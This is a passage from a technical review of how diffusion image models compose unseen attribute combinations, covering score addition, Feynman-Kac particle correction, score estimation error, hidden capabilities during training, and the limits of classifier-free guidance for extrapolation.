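*CompSlider* (2025), a system for adjusting several attributes of an image at once, also changes the training. Age and smiling are correlated in face data, so moving the slider for one can change the other. The system therefore trains on random combinations of slider values as well as those found in real images, with an extra loss to keep the attributes separate.

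The training objective can also matter. Farid and colleagues trained a diffusion model and MaskGIT, which predicts discrete image tokens, on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling, then tested them on the remaining combinations. Success was associated with a continuous training objective, and adding one to MaskGIT partly restored its ability to compose. Training for longer may not help. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off during training, and the part of the network that encodes the condition did not by itself explain the failures.

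The case for crediting the sampler is strongest when the same trained network fails on a direct request for a combination but succeeds when its scores are added. The calculation with three circle classes describes this situation. Even there, the sampler depends on accurate predictions for large blue, small red and large red, which the network learned in training, and on a person who knows to subtract large red.

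An experiment could separate the contributions of training and the sampler by training one network normally and another with an independence penalty, then testing both with direct requests and with score addition. If addition helped only the network with the penalty, the sampler would be relying on structure that training had to create. If addition also worked on the ordinary network, where the direct request failed, the combination would have come from the sampler. Near a small blue circle, the ordinary network must make accurate predictions for three classes whose training images all look different from that circle, a difficulty that the calculation with exact Gaussians leaves out.

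## Why adding scores fails far from the training data

Score addition can fail because a trained network's scores are only estimates. Soiffer and colleagues found that when a combination lies far from all the training data, errors in these estimates can ruin the result, and that a more sophisticated sampler often made it worse.

### Sampling error and score error

A sampler can miss the intended combination even if the network is perfect, because adding scores and adding noise do not commute. This is sampling error. The network's scores can also be wrong, so that the combination they define is not the true one. Soiffer and colleagues call this score estimation error. For any distance d between distributions,

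d(output, true combination) ≤ d(output, model's combination) + d(model's combination, true combination)

The first term on the right is the sampling error and the second is the score estimation error. The triangle inequality gives only an upper limit, since the two errors may partly cancel.

Score errors are likely to be largest where the network had the least training data. The training loss averages squared errors over noised training images, so a region with almost no images adds almost nothing to the loss, however bad the predictions there are. Soiffer and colleagues call a combination out-of-distribution if its typical samples lie where all the source distributions have low density. The small blue circle is an extreme case, because its density is zero in every source distribution before noise is added.

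### Correcting the sampler with weighted particles

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for removing the sampling error. The method runs a group of samples, called particles, side by side and repeatedly chooses among them, whereas the MCMC samplers of Du and colleagues take extra steps at each noise level.

The method first defines a path of densities from noise to the target. At each noise level, the density on the path is the product of the noised source densities, each raised to its weight. The score of this product is the weighted sum that ordinary score addition uses, and at zero noise the product is the target. But the density of particles that follow this score still departs from the path, because their movement alone does not change it at the rate the path requires. The mismatch between the two rates at each point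 is called the residual.

Each particle has a weight that keeps track of the residual. In one denoising step, the logarithm of the weight grows by

½ βₜ × (squared length of the combined score − weighted sum of the squared lengths of the separate scores)

apart from a constant that is the same for all particles. For two conditions a and b with weights of 1 and a base distribution with a weight of −1, this simplifies to

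βₜ × (score for a − base score) · (score for b − base score)

The dot means multiplying the two differences pixel by pixel and adding up the results. So a particle gains weight when the two conditions push the same pixels in the same direction, and loses weight when they push them in opposite directions.

The sampler then resamples by drawing a new group of particles in proportion to the weights. Suppose one of four particles has three times the weight of each of the others. It has half the total weight, so it gets two of the four places, and one of the other particles drops out. All four start the next step with equal weights, and fresh noise makes the two copies drift apart. A deterministic sampler would leave the copies identical, so it suits this method less well. At the end, the sampler keeps one particle from the group. If the group has only one particle from the start, resampling does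 nothing and the method is ordinary score addition.

The same correction applies to guidance with a single condition, where the log-weight grows by ½ βₜ s(s − 1) times the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. This is the term in Jiang and Ma's formula with the opposite sign, so the weights restore the images that guided sampling makes too rare. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the method to other combinations of models, such as mixtures and ratios.

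Skreta and colleagues tried the correction on SDXL with eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two different colours. On GenEval, an automated check of whether an image matches its prompt, ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 scored 0.16 and the corrected sampler at s = 5.5 scored 0.27. But the corrected sampler used 64 particles for each finished image as well as a different guidance scale, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the correction. The particles in a group also ended up nearly identical, because a few had almost all the weight. Reducing the weights and resampling during only part of the process gave more variety and a score of 0.28.

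The derivation assumes exact scores, and adding particles does not make up for inexact ones. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) gives an error bound with one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of particles and a separate term for the error from the learned score.

### When there is nothing to correct

If the sources are factorized conditionals, each condition changes only its own pixels. The two score differences then have no pixels in common, so their dot product is zero. Soiffer and colleagues prove that, with exact scores, the residual is zero at every noise level for any number of such conditions. All particles then keep equal weights, so the corrected sampler behaves like the ordinary one.

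A learned network's predictions are slightly off everywhere, so the dot product is no longer exactly zero, and its value comes entirely from these errors. Resampling then copies the particles whose errors happen to give them the largest weights. Adding particles can make the result worse, because there are more extreme cases to copy.

### A test with two numbers

Soiffer and colleagues measured this on data with two numbers per sample. The base has variance 1 in both numbers. One source is a Gaussian that raises only the first variance to 10, and the other raises only the second to 10, so the correct combination has variance 10 in both.

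That target extends well beyond the sources. About 10% of its samples have both numbers more than 3.16 from zero, compared with about 0.05% of samples from either source.

To put the target inside the training data instead, they gave the base a variance of 10, which makes the target variance 1. They also ran versions with base variances of 20 and 1.1, which break the factorization because each source then differs from the base in both numbers.

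The table shows the average error over 30 runs, with learned scores from networks trained on 10,000 samples. The error is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two sets of points onto many random lines and measures how far the points on each line must move to match.

| Target and sources | Scores | 1 particle | 16 particles | 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training data, factorized | Learned | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
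| | Exact | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Inside the training data, not factorized | Learned | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| | Exact | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Outside the training data, factorized | Learned | 0.395 | 1.970 | 2.821 |
| | Exact | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| Outside the training data, not factorized | Learned | 0.852 | 2.012 | 2.832 |
| | Exact | 0.638 | 0.098 | 0.082 |

Inside the training data, the correction helps when the sources are not factorized and makes almost no difference when they are, as intended. Outside the training data, it still works with exact scores, but with learned scores the error grows about sevenfold in the factorized case. The tests with exact scores use the same sampler, so the learned scores must be responsible.

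Poor training can cause the same problem even inside the training data. With only 100 training samples and factorized sources, the error there rose from 0.35 with one particle to 0.53 with 256.

Ordinary score addition did not do so badly in the factorized case outside the training data. The target there is √10 times as wide as the target inside the training data, so the same relative error gives a larger distance. Relative to the target's width, the error with one particle was about 12% outside and 7% inside. It reached 89% only with 256 particles. The ordinary sampler's error outside the training data also fell with more training samples, from 0.97 with 100 to 0.56 with 1,000.

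When the sources were not factorized, the ordinary sampler had an error of 0.64 with exact scores and 0.85 with learned ones, so sampling alone caused a large error. The available correction, however, needs more accurate scores than the network provides.

Subtraction makes such combinations sensitive to small mistakes. In the factorized case outside the training data, the inverse variance of each number in the target is

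1/10 + 1 − 1 = 0.1

Because the last term cancels most of the total, a small change in it has a large effect. Raising the base variance from 1 to 1.1 lowers that term from 1 to 0.91 and reduces the target variance from 10 to 5.2. An error of that size in a learned score could distort the combination just as much.

### Clusters and separately trained models

Using more particles can sometimes reduce the error outside the training data. Soiffer and colleagues also combined mixtures of Gaussians whose target lay between the sources' clusters, where every source had low density. With learned scores, the error fell from 3.96 with one particle to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256. The ordinary sampler was so inaccurate here that even an unreliable correction improved the result.

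Soiffer and colleagues repeated the experiments with a separate network for each source. In the mixture test, these networks kept improving as particles were added, from 3.85 with one particle to 1.36 with 256. In the other tests, they generally did worse than a single shared network. In the factorized Gaussian test outside the training data, their error rose from 0.76 with one particle to 4.74 with 256. The researchers suggest that sharing weights between conditions makes the network's predictions more consistent where it has little data. If so, how well adding scores works depends partly on how the network was trained, even though the addition happens during sampling.

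### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

For a more realistic test, Soiffer and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model, to make pictures of living rooms. Each room was empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was a framed painting or a coffee table. A painting hangs on the wall, so it rarely shares pixels with the couch, while a coffee table has to share floor space with it. The researchers trained diffusion models on 2,000 images per class and compared sampling with one particle to sampling with 16.

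In the training data, each of the four classes made up a quarter of the base distribution. Ordinary score addition usually produced both a couch and a painting but sometimes left one out, and using 16 particles fixed this. With a coffee table, the ordinary sampler often warped the room and failed to produce both objects, but using 16 particles again produced both.

Outside the training data, 95% of the base images were empty rooms, and about 1.7% were rooms with both objects. The ordinary sampler sometimes produced a couch and a painting together, but often produced only one of them. With 16 particles, the results were similar but tended to be more warped. Couches and coffee tables never appeared together, and the warping was severe.

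Soiffer and colleagues count the missing objects as failures because they expect the target to consist almost entirely of rooms with both. But their class weights do not seem to give that target. If the classes do not overlap, each class's share of the combination is proportional to its share under one condition, times its share under the other, divided by its share in the base. They describe the two conditions as skewed like the base, which would put 95% on one object alone and 1.7% on each of the other classes. For the main classes this gives

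couch alone: 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95

second object alone: 0.017 × 0.95 / 0.017 = 0.95

both objects: 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017

Rooms with both objects would then be less than 1% of the target, so a sampler that mostly drew one object would be sampling correctly. The same calculation gives 96% for the test inside the training data, as intended. The warping is still a failure, because the training images had been screened for such damage. But the missing objects are weak evidence that score addition failed. The comparison also relies on sample images, without a count of successes.

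### Cases where addition still works

Adding scores can work for unseen combinations when each part of the image remains familiar. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on images of two handwritten digits side by side, leaving out some pairs. They compared guidance on the whole pair with adding separate scores for the left and right digits. In a test with 300 images for each of eight unseen pairs, adding the scores reduced the diffusion model's errors from 323 to 171. Most of the benefit came early, as adding the scores during only the first 15% of sampling raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%.

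The pair is new, but each half looks like half of a training image, so a network that treats the halves separately can predict both accurately. This may also explain how Bradley and colleagues could add several objects to scenes after training on one object at a time. The Gaussian test also had separate parts, but its network was fully connected, so its design did not keep the two numbers separate. Factorized conditionals alone therefore do not ensure that a network learns accurate scores.

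### Whether a better sampler could fix it

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, for some realistic combinations, "no inference-time technique can efficiently produce samples from the target distribution". An inference-time technique changes only the sampling, not the trained network. They do not prove the conjecture or specify exactly which combinations it covers. Their theorems concern exact scores and do not establish how large a network's errors must be.

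The underlying idea is plausible, because two networks can be equally accurate on the training distributions and still disagree in a region those distributions hardly reach. A sampler that has only one of these networks has no information about whether that network's scores there are right. But real networks do not behave arbitrarily in such regions, and the experiments tested only ordinary score addition and one kind of correction.

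*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that some reweightings of a diffusion model's distribution are intractable to sample, even with an idealised model of the original distribution, while others can always be sampled efficiently. This result concerns the limits of computation when the model is right, so it doesn't settle the conjecture, which is mainly about models that are wrong.

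Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026) come closest to a published reply in *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models*. They agree that more particles can't remove a model's errors, and they identify a further problem with Feynman-Kac correction. Its weight formula assumes that the learned scores at different noise levels are consistent with each other, as they would be in a real diffusion process. Learned scores generally aren't, so the corrected sampler can miss even the combination that the model defines. This counts as sampling error in the error split, although imperfect scores cause it.

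Wen and colleagues fix both problems during sampling, but their method needs a formula for the true density, up to a constant factor. Physics provides one for molecules, but nobody has one for a small blue circle or a furnished room. For alanine dipeptide, a small test molecule, they adapted a model trained at 800 kelvin to 300 kelvin. Using the formula reduced the error in the distribution of two key angles from 0.51 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the formula adds information that the network lacks.

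Soiffer and colleagues limit their claim to "vanilla" conditional models, meaning networks with standard training and no design features meant to help them compose. They expect progress to come from changes to training or architecture. Bradley's local network is one such change. The experiments by Soiffer and colleagues use only weights of 1, 1 and −1 and do not vary the guidance scale, so their results do not show whether a larger s on a single request would move samples toward an unseen combination or away from it.

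## Does guidance help before the model can compose?

In 2024, Park and colleagues tested whether guidance could make their circle models draw small blue circles before the models had learned to combine size with colour, and concluded that it could not. They saved copies of each model during training and tried several ways of getting small blue circles from these copies. Their evidence about when the models learned to compose is fairly detailed, but their evidence about guidance is a single figure.

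### How the models learn colour and size

The network was a small U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Park and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. To score its images, they trained classifiers on 4,096 circles per class, and these made no mistakes on a held-out test set.

The classifiers' average probabilities for "blue" and "small" give each saved copy a point on a chart, and these points trace a path as training continues. When the request is for a small blue circle, the path should end at (1, 1), where every circle is blue and small.

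Park and colleagues explain the shape of these paths by concept signal, their name for how much an image changes when the value of a concept changes. They varied it by changing how much the two colours differed and how much the two sizes differed. In a weak colour setting, red is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). In a strong one, red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The squared difference between red and blue is 0.08 in the weak setting and 1.28 in the strong one. Because the training loss is a squared error, confusing the colours adds roughly sixteen times as much to the loss in the strong setting. As expected, models learned colour faster when the colours differed more, and size faster when the sizes differed more.

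When one signal was stronger than the other, the path for small blue circles first headed toward the training class that shared the stronger concept. This is called concept memorization. The path then turned sharply toward (1, 1). With a large imbalance, it came very close to the training class, and the model took much longer to draw small blue circles. The turn is hard to spot in ordinary loss and accuracy curves.

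Park and colleagues also wrote an equation that reproduces these paths. In it, the model moves toward a target that shifts from the training class to the small blue circle along an S-shaped curve. The equation assumes this shift, so it doesn't explain why the paths turn.

### Getting small blue circles from a half-trained model

Park and colleagues suspected that by the time a path turns, the model has already learned to control colour and size separately, even though it still draws the wrong circles. To test this, they chose a fairly weak colour contrast, trained five models from different random starts, and compared four methods.

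| Method | What the experimenter changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | Some runs near 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, others fail |
| Overprompting | The colour values in the request | Consistent success from about 6,000 steps |
| Latent intervention | The embedding of the request | Consistent success from about 6,000 steps |
| Embedding patching | The layers that produce the embedding | Success at about the same time in some runs only |

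The gap between 6,000 and 8,000 steps is the main evidence for what the researchers call a hidden capability. *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, a workshop version of the work, makes the stronger claim that models can learn to compose "long before" they show it. In the circle runs that succeed, the gap is about a quarter of the training time the model needs to show the ability.

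Embedding patching replaces the layers that turn a request into an embedding, in a copy of the model from earlier in training, with those from the fully trained model. If the earlier copy then draws small blue circles, its other layers could already do so and lacked only a usable embedding. Park and colleagues report that this works when the fully trained model responds to the ordinary prompt. Failure in the other runs is less surprising, since their final embedding layers may be no better than the early ones. Park and colleagues conclude only that the two parts of the network "might" learn their roles at different times in some runs.

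The gap was much larger with photographs of faces. In the test that left out women with hats, latent interventions began to produce them after about 500,000 training steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed after two million. A second test left out smiling women and used 30,000 photographs from each of the other three classes. The path turned there too, but the model never fully reached the missing combination, and progress on one concept tended to undo progress on the other.

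Overprompting also outperformed the ordinary prompt when labels were incomplete. Park and colleagues used circles and triangles in two colours, left out blue triangles, and deleted the colour from some of the red triangles' labels. The model learned more slowly as they masked more of these labels. With half of them masked, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

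### The test with guidance

Park and colleagues trained the model for guidance by replacing the condition with their unconventional null condition, a vector of −1s, in 20% of training steps. They call the guidance scale w, but their formula starts from the unconditional prediction, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. They reasoned that if a model cannot compose before the turn, no guidance scale should make it draw small blue circles before then.

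They plotted the paths for all four classes at a range of scales. At every scale, the path for small blue circles started toward a training class and then turned sharply toward the correct corner. The turn was, if anything, sharper with guidance. They conclude that a model must learn to compose before guidance can improve its results on unseen combinations.

In the early part of their paths, the guided and unguided images followed the same kind of detour, which supports this conclusion. If guidance could supply the missing combination, the guided images should have moved toward small blue circles while the unguided ones were still close to a training class. This is direct evidence for the amplification view, from a model whose missing class was known exactly.

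The sharpness of the turn is much weaker evidence, because guidance can make a gradual gain look sudden, as in the earlier worked example.

The figure also doesn't show when in training each path turns. Its axes are colour and size, not training steps, so two paths with the same shape could turn thousands of steps apart. Guidance might bring success forward from 8,000 steps to 7,000 without changing the shape of the path. The main text states that guidance "only becomes effective after this transition", but doesn't give accuracies for each guidance scale and training step.

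The model responds to overprompting from about 6,000 steps and, in the successful runs, to the ordinary prompt from about 8,000. Guidance uses the ordinary prompt, so it matters when guidance starts to work. If it worked at 6,000 steps, it would be another way to bring out an ability that the ordinary prompt alone does not. If it worked only near 8,000, the model would also need a partly correct response to the prompt before guidance could help.

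The runs in which the ordinary prompt never worked would be even more informative. If guidance worked in those runs, it would be doing much more than improving a nearly correct answer. If it failed while overprompting succeeded, then having the capability, as Park and colleagues define it, would not be enough for guidance to work. The code is public and each training run takes 20 minutes, so a table of accuracy by training step and guidance scale should take fairly little compute to produce.

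The figure doesn't need precise accuracies to support the qualitative claim that no tested scale removed the detour. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, because most of their conclusions were qualitative. Their repeated runs without guidance gave consistent paths, so the detour itself is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but these runs don't rule out a modest benefit from guidance shortly before the turn.

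### A hidden ability or a weak one

The case against early guidance also depends on the results at 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues scored overprompting by trying five colour settings and reporting the best accuracy. The mildest setting was the ordinary prompt, so overprompting could score worse than ordinary prompting only by chance. For latent interventions, they tried four strengths for adding "blue" and four for removing "large", or 16 combinations.

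Choosing the best of several settings inflates the score, but not by enough to explain these results. If a model drew the four kinds of circle at random, its true accuracy would be 25% under every setting. With 32 images per setting, the best of 16 settings would score about 39% on average. The interventions came close to 100%, and choosing the best setting in the same way had not produced success earlier in training. Choosing the strength on one run and testing it on the others would still give a cleaner comparison.

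A harder objection is that the definition of capability is circular. If anything an intervention can bring out counts as something the model already knew, no result could show that the intervention supplied it. The best reply is that the interventions failed until about 6,000 steps, even though their directions and strengths stayed the same throughout. If they could create small blue circles by themselves, they should have worked as soon as the model could draw large blue circles and small red ones. The model must have learned something in between that the interventions depended on.

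However, the model may have learned only a weak response to colour. On a scale of blueness where the red in the training images is 0 and the blue is 1, the strongest overprompt, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), corresponds to a requested blueness of 2.75, judging by its red and blue values. The table assumes that, for small circles, the model produces a quarter of the requested blueness, and that the classifier labels a circle blue when its blueness is above 0.5. Its values come from the earlier simplified calculation, in which guidance pushes the response away from the training average of 1/3.

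| Method | Blueness | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.25 | Red |
| Guidance at s = 3 | 0.08 | Red |
| Guidance at s = 7.5 | −0.29 | Red |
| Strongest overprompt | 0.69 | Blue |
| Strongest overprompt with guidance at s = 3 | 1.40 | Blue |

In this example, overprompting succeeds, but guidance on the ordinary prompt makes the same model's colour worse. Overprompting can make up for a weak response by asking for more blue, while guidance helps only if the response is already bluer than the average. The two methods would therefore start to work at different points in training, and a model could pass the test for having the capability while guidance still made its output worse.

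As Park and colleagues deleted the colour from more labels, requests for blue triangles produced blue triangles, then purple ones, and finally red ones. A model can evidently respond weakly to a combination, at least when its labels are incomplete. A response that stayed weak could also explain runs in which overprompting works and the ordinary prompt never does.

### Reaching a combination with help

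Measuring what each method achieves can avoid the circularity, because it doesn't require deciding what the model "really" knows. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) defines reachability as the share of images generated using a particular method that contain the requested combination. A combination can therefore be reachable by one method but not by another.

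The models were trained on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The full dataset had 54 combinations with 1,000 images each. The experiment compared ordinary prompting with steering, which adds a fixed vector to either the prompt embedding or the network's narrowest layer. With balanced data, prompting and steering the embedding were both over 90% accurate.

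Steering worked better than prompting when the data were biased. In one dataset, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts for a blue square or a red circle at the back failed, while steering, especially of the embedding, produced them with moderately high accuracy. In another test, no training image had a square in front, though squares still appeared at the back. Prompting could not produce a square in front, but steering the embedding did so more than half the time.

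Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues train each steering vector on images of the target combination, so the vector can carry information that the model never received in training, even though the network's own weights stay fixed. This makes the steering result weaker evidence for hidden capabilities than it looks. Overprompting and guidance are better evidence in this respect, because overprompting needs no pictures of small blue circles and guidance uses only the prompt and the null condition.

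Steering with a trained vector did not work for every combination, which suggests that the network contributes a good deal. In some of the tests where a concept never appeared in a given position, every method had close to zero accuracy. When captions named fewer than two of the four properties, average accuracy fell below 30% even with steering.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) makes the related point that, for AI models in general, a successful prompt shows that a capability exists, but a failed one doesn't show that it is absent. It proposes using optimised prompts to measure a "conditional distance" to a capability. For the circle models, this suggests asking how much help a saved copy needs to compose, rather than whether it can. A copy that needs slightly bluer colour values is closer to composing than one that needs a vector trained on small blue circles.

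### Why the gain can look sudden

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, had already found sudden gains in a similar task and offered a simpler explanation. Their images varied in shape, colour and size, with two values for each. Training covered four of the eight classes. At around the 20th pass through the data, models learned the unseen classes that differed from a training class in one concept. They learned the small blue triangle, which differed in two, at around the 40th.

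Their explanation is that a combination counts as correct only if every concept in it is correct. Suppose a model has a probability p of learning each of n separate abilities at any training step, and never forgets one. After k steps, the probability that it has learned all of them is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, this probability passes one half after 7 steps for one ability, 15 steps for three, and 26 steps for ten. The more abilities a task needs, the longer the score stays near zero before it climbs.

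This formula assumes that a model that has learned the separate abilities can combine them without learning anything else. If so, a model that fails to draw a small blue triangle still lacks control of one of the concepts. The formula doesn't cover a model that controls colour for large objects but not for small ones, which is closer to the problem in the circle task.

Multiplication also explains less of their own result than it first appears to. In the example of the small blue triangle, the model had shape and size mostly right well before colour. When those two accuracies are near 1, the product of all three is close to the colour accuracy, so the late jump must come mainly from colour. Multiplication cannot explain the turns Park and colleagues found either, because their charts plot colour and size separately.

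Guidance could seem to give a model a new ability to compose when it has only made each concept more reliable. If guidance raised the accuracy for each of three concepts from 70% to 90%, and errors in the three were independent, the share of fully correct images would rise from 34% to 73%. A test should therefore report the accuracy for each concept as well as for the combination.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, developed a theory of the turn itself. They replaced the diffusion model with a network that learns to copy its input. Each training cluster lies along its own axis, which represents one concept, and the test point combines all of them. For a network with a single layer and small starting weights, the output for concept i after training time τ has covered a share of about

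1 − exp(−aᵢ τ), where aᵢ = vᵢ² + mᵢ²/n

of the distance to its target. Here mᵢ is the cluster's distance from the origin, which plays the role of concept signal, vᵢ is the spread of its data along that axis, and n is the number of concepts. With two concepts at distances of 1 and 2 and little spread, the stronger one learns about four times as fast. At τ = 1, the network has covered over 85% of the distance for the stronger concept and about 40% for the weaker one. This gives a curved path, but no reversal.

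In a two-layer network, progress toward an unseen combination can reverse during training. Some weights in the combined network connect each concept in the input to the same concept in the output, while cross-weights connect one concept to another. All of these weights start close to zero. At first, the cross-weights can happen to push the output toward the unseen combination, so the network seems to be learning to compose. Then the weight for the strongest concept grows large and suppresses the cross-weights attached to it, and the output swings back toward a training cluster. The weight for the weaker concept grows only later, turning the output toward the combination again.

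Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the size and colour experiment with diffusion models. The paths bent toward the class with the stronger signal before reaching the small blue circle, and the error on that circle fell, rose and fell again.

The theory does not include guidance, but it suggests why the timing of a guidance test matters. An early move toward small blue circles may come from cross-weights that the model is about to lose. Guidance could strengthen this temporary response and improve the images even if the model has no lasting ability to compose. The theory also allows for lasting failure, because suppression can leave the weight for a concept near zero before it starts to grow. If a diffusion model failed in this way, guidance would have very little to amplify.

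The theory also helps with the question of hidden and weak abilities. Weights grow roughly exponentially at first, so a response can exist long before it is large enough to notice. This would explain why interventions of different strengths start working at almost the same time. If a response triples every 200 steps, a method that amplifies it threefold starts working only 200 steps earlier. But then the ordinary prompt should also start working soon after overprompting does. A gap of 2,000 steps, or a prompt that never works, needs further explanation, such as the slow learning of embeddings that Park and colleagues propose.

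Some diffusion models learn to compose gradually. Farid and colleagues trained models on the shapes that Okawa's group had used, after compressing the images with one of two kinds of encoder. The models learned unseen combinations gradually when the encoder produced continuous values and more abruptly when it was trained to produce discrete codes, though both kinds of model composed well by the end. These results concern ordinary prompts, so a hidden ability could still have appeared suddenly in either case. But they show that how abruptly the images improve depends partly on the encoder.

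### More concepts and more objects

Circles with two properties make composition easy to learn, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation. When they added background colour as a third concept and made size the strongest signal, the model still got two of the unseen classes wrong after 80,000 training steps. The paths nevertheless turned sharply in the direction of background colour, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had learned to control it. They did not repeat the guidance test in this harder setting.

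More images of the same classes may not help much either. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, the number of different combinations in the training set mattered more than the number of images.

Scenes with several objects pose a different problem. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, a fixed encoder that already separated the concepts improved accuracy only slightly. In the circle models, the embedding seems to make the ordinary prompt fail, at least in some runs. If failures with several objects come instead from the layers that build the image, there may be much less hidden ability for overprompting or guidance to bring out.

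## Does a larger guidance scale extend what the model can generate?

In the most direct test so far, guidance let a model draw circles two pixels larger in radius than it could without guidance, but large guidance scales made the results much worse. Sethi and colleagues ran this test in the Visual Generative Lab, their framework for training small diffusion models on computer-drawn shapes. The test covered sizes outside the training range, not new combinations such as a small blue circle.

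### What the models do without guidance

Each training image in the Visual Generative Lab comes with exact values for the properties it shows, such as a radius in pixels. Generated images are scored with simple measurements, which avoids relying on a classifier that may misjudge unfamiliar images. A circle counts as the right size if its radius is within about 5% of the requested radius. Positions must be within 2 pixels, angles within 5 degrees, and counts exact.

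| Property | Training range | Tested outside the range | Accuracy on unseen values inside the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond the range | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 100% | 68.0% |
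| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | None to test | 52.5% |

Training runs that differed only in their random start gave very different results outside the training range. Of ten rotation models, four handled nearly every angle, while three failed near 0°, the angle furthest from that range. One of the three count models failed on every new number except 0.

A radius of 25 isn't difficult in itself; the radii a model can draw depend on the radii it was trained on. A model trained on radii from 11 to 26 could draw circles with radii up to at least 32, while one trained on radii from 9 to 16 reached only 18.

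Requesting one out-of-range value can also make the model get in-range properties wrong. When Sethi and colleagues asked a model conditioned on size, position, shape and colour for an out-of-range position, it drew the right shape in only 32% of images, though the colour was always right. An out-of-range size did not have this effect.

### Guidance scales from 1 to 100

For the guidance test, Sethi and colleagues trained one new size model and dropped the condition in 10% of training steps. They then varied the guidance scale from 1 to 100 and generated 20 images for each radius.

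Guidance scales up to 4 improved accuracy both inside and outside the training range, and the largest radius the model could draw in at least half of its attempts rose from 22 to 24. Larger scales lowered accuracy in both cases, and at s = 10 and above, accuracy outside the range stayed below 10%. A model that always drew the nearest training radius would score 7.1%, because a circle of radius 20 is close enough to count as one of radius 21. Strong guidance therefore left the model with almost no ability to extrapolate.

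Outside the range, this model was less accurate at every guidance scale than the three models trained without dropout, which averaged 51.5%. All three reached a radius of 24 without guidance, and one reached 26. Guidance may only have recovered some of what the model lost by being trained with dropout.

It is hard to be sure from a single training run that dropout caused this result. The result fits the warning in *Concept-TRAK* that dropping the condition harms composition, and the failures that Farid and colleagues found after deleting single factors from labels. When a model is conditioned on only one property, deleting that factor drops the whole condition. But both papers concern unseen combinations, and neither measured extrapolation.

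### Why a larger scale adds so little

The earlier calculation with blueness and smallness gave the conditional and unconditional distributions the same spread, so guidance could move the average without limit. A request for an exact radius is different, because circles drawn for one request vary much less in size than circles across the whole training set.

Suppose a model asked for a radius of 25 draws circles that average 23, with a variance of 1. The training radii average 12.5, with a variance of 21.25. If both distributions are Gaussian, the scores are exact, and the sampler adds fresh noise in small steps, the guided average is

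23 + (23 − 12.5) × 1/(21.25 − 1) × [1 − (1/21.25)^(s−1)]

At s = 2 this is 23.49. The term in square brackets never exceeds 1, so no scale can raise the average above 23.52, but the scoring rule requires about 23.7.

Guidance also narrows the spread of generated sizes around their average. If the model already gets a radius right about half the time, a small shift and a narrower spread could make it right nearly always. At larger radii, where the average is clearly too small, guidance would only make the wrong size more consistent. This would explain a gain of one or two radii.

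The calculation assumes exact scores, so it doesn't explain the collapse at large guidance scales. Guidance multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, including any errors in it, and the conditional prediction is probably least accurate for sizes the network never trained on.

Changing how the model received the size had a much larger effect than guidance did. The standard model passes the number through a learned linear layer. Sethi and colleagues replaced this with a sinusoidal embedding, which represents the number as a set of sine-wave values, and accuracy outside the range fell from 51.5% to 7.1%. Neither increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images nor using a model about fourteen times as large made a clear difference.

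### Covering more combinations

A model that can't draw a circle of radius 30 might still combine a familiar size with a familiar colour. Sethi and colleagues tested unseen combinations, always without guidance, and found that covering more of the possible combinations in the training set helped most.

In the colour-and-shape test mentioned earlier, accuracy on withheld combinations rose from 38.4% when the training set covered 8 of the 32 combinations to 89.6% with 16 and 100% with 24. The training set had about 15,000 images in each case, so the improvement came from covering more combinations rather than from adding images.

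For withheld combinations of colour and count, count accuracy rose from 38.2% when training covered a quarter of the combinations to 97.4% when it covered three quarters. Colour accuracy rose from 79.9% to 99.9%. The effect of coverage is harder to isolate here, because the training set and the number of training steps grew along with it. Count accuracy also did not improve steadily, and was still 37.7% when training covered half the combinations.

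Coverage didn't help every pair of attributes. For shape and count, models trained on three quarters of the combinations drew the right shapes in only 10.0% of images and the right number in 46.4%. In most of the images, objects touched and merged.

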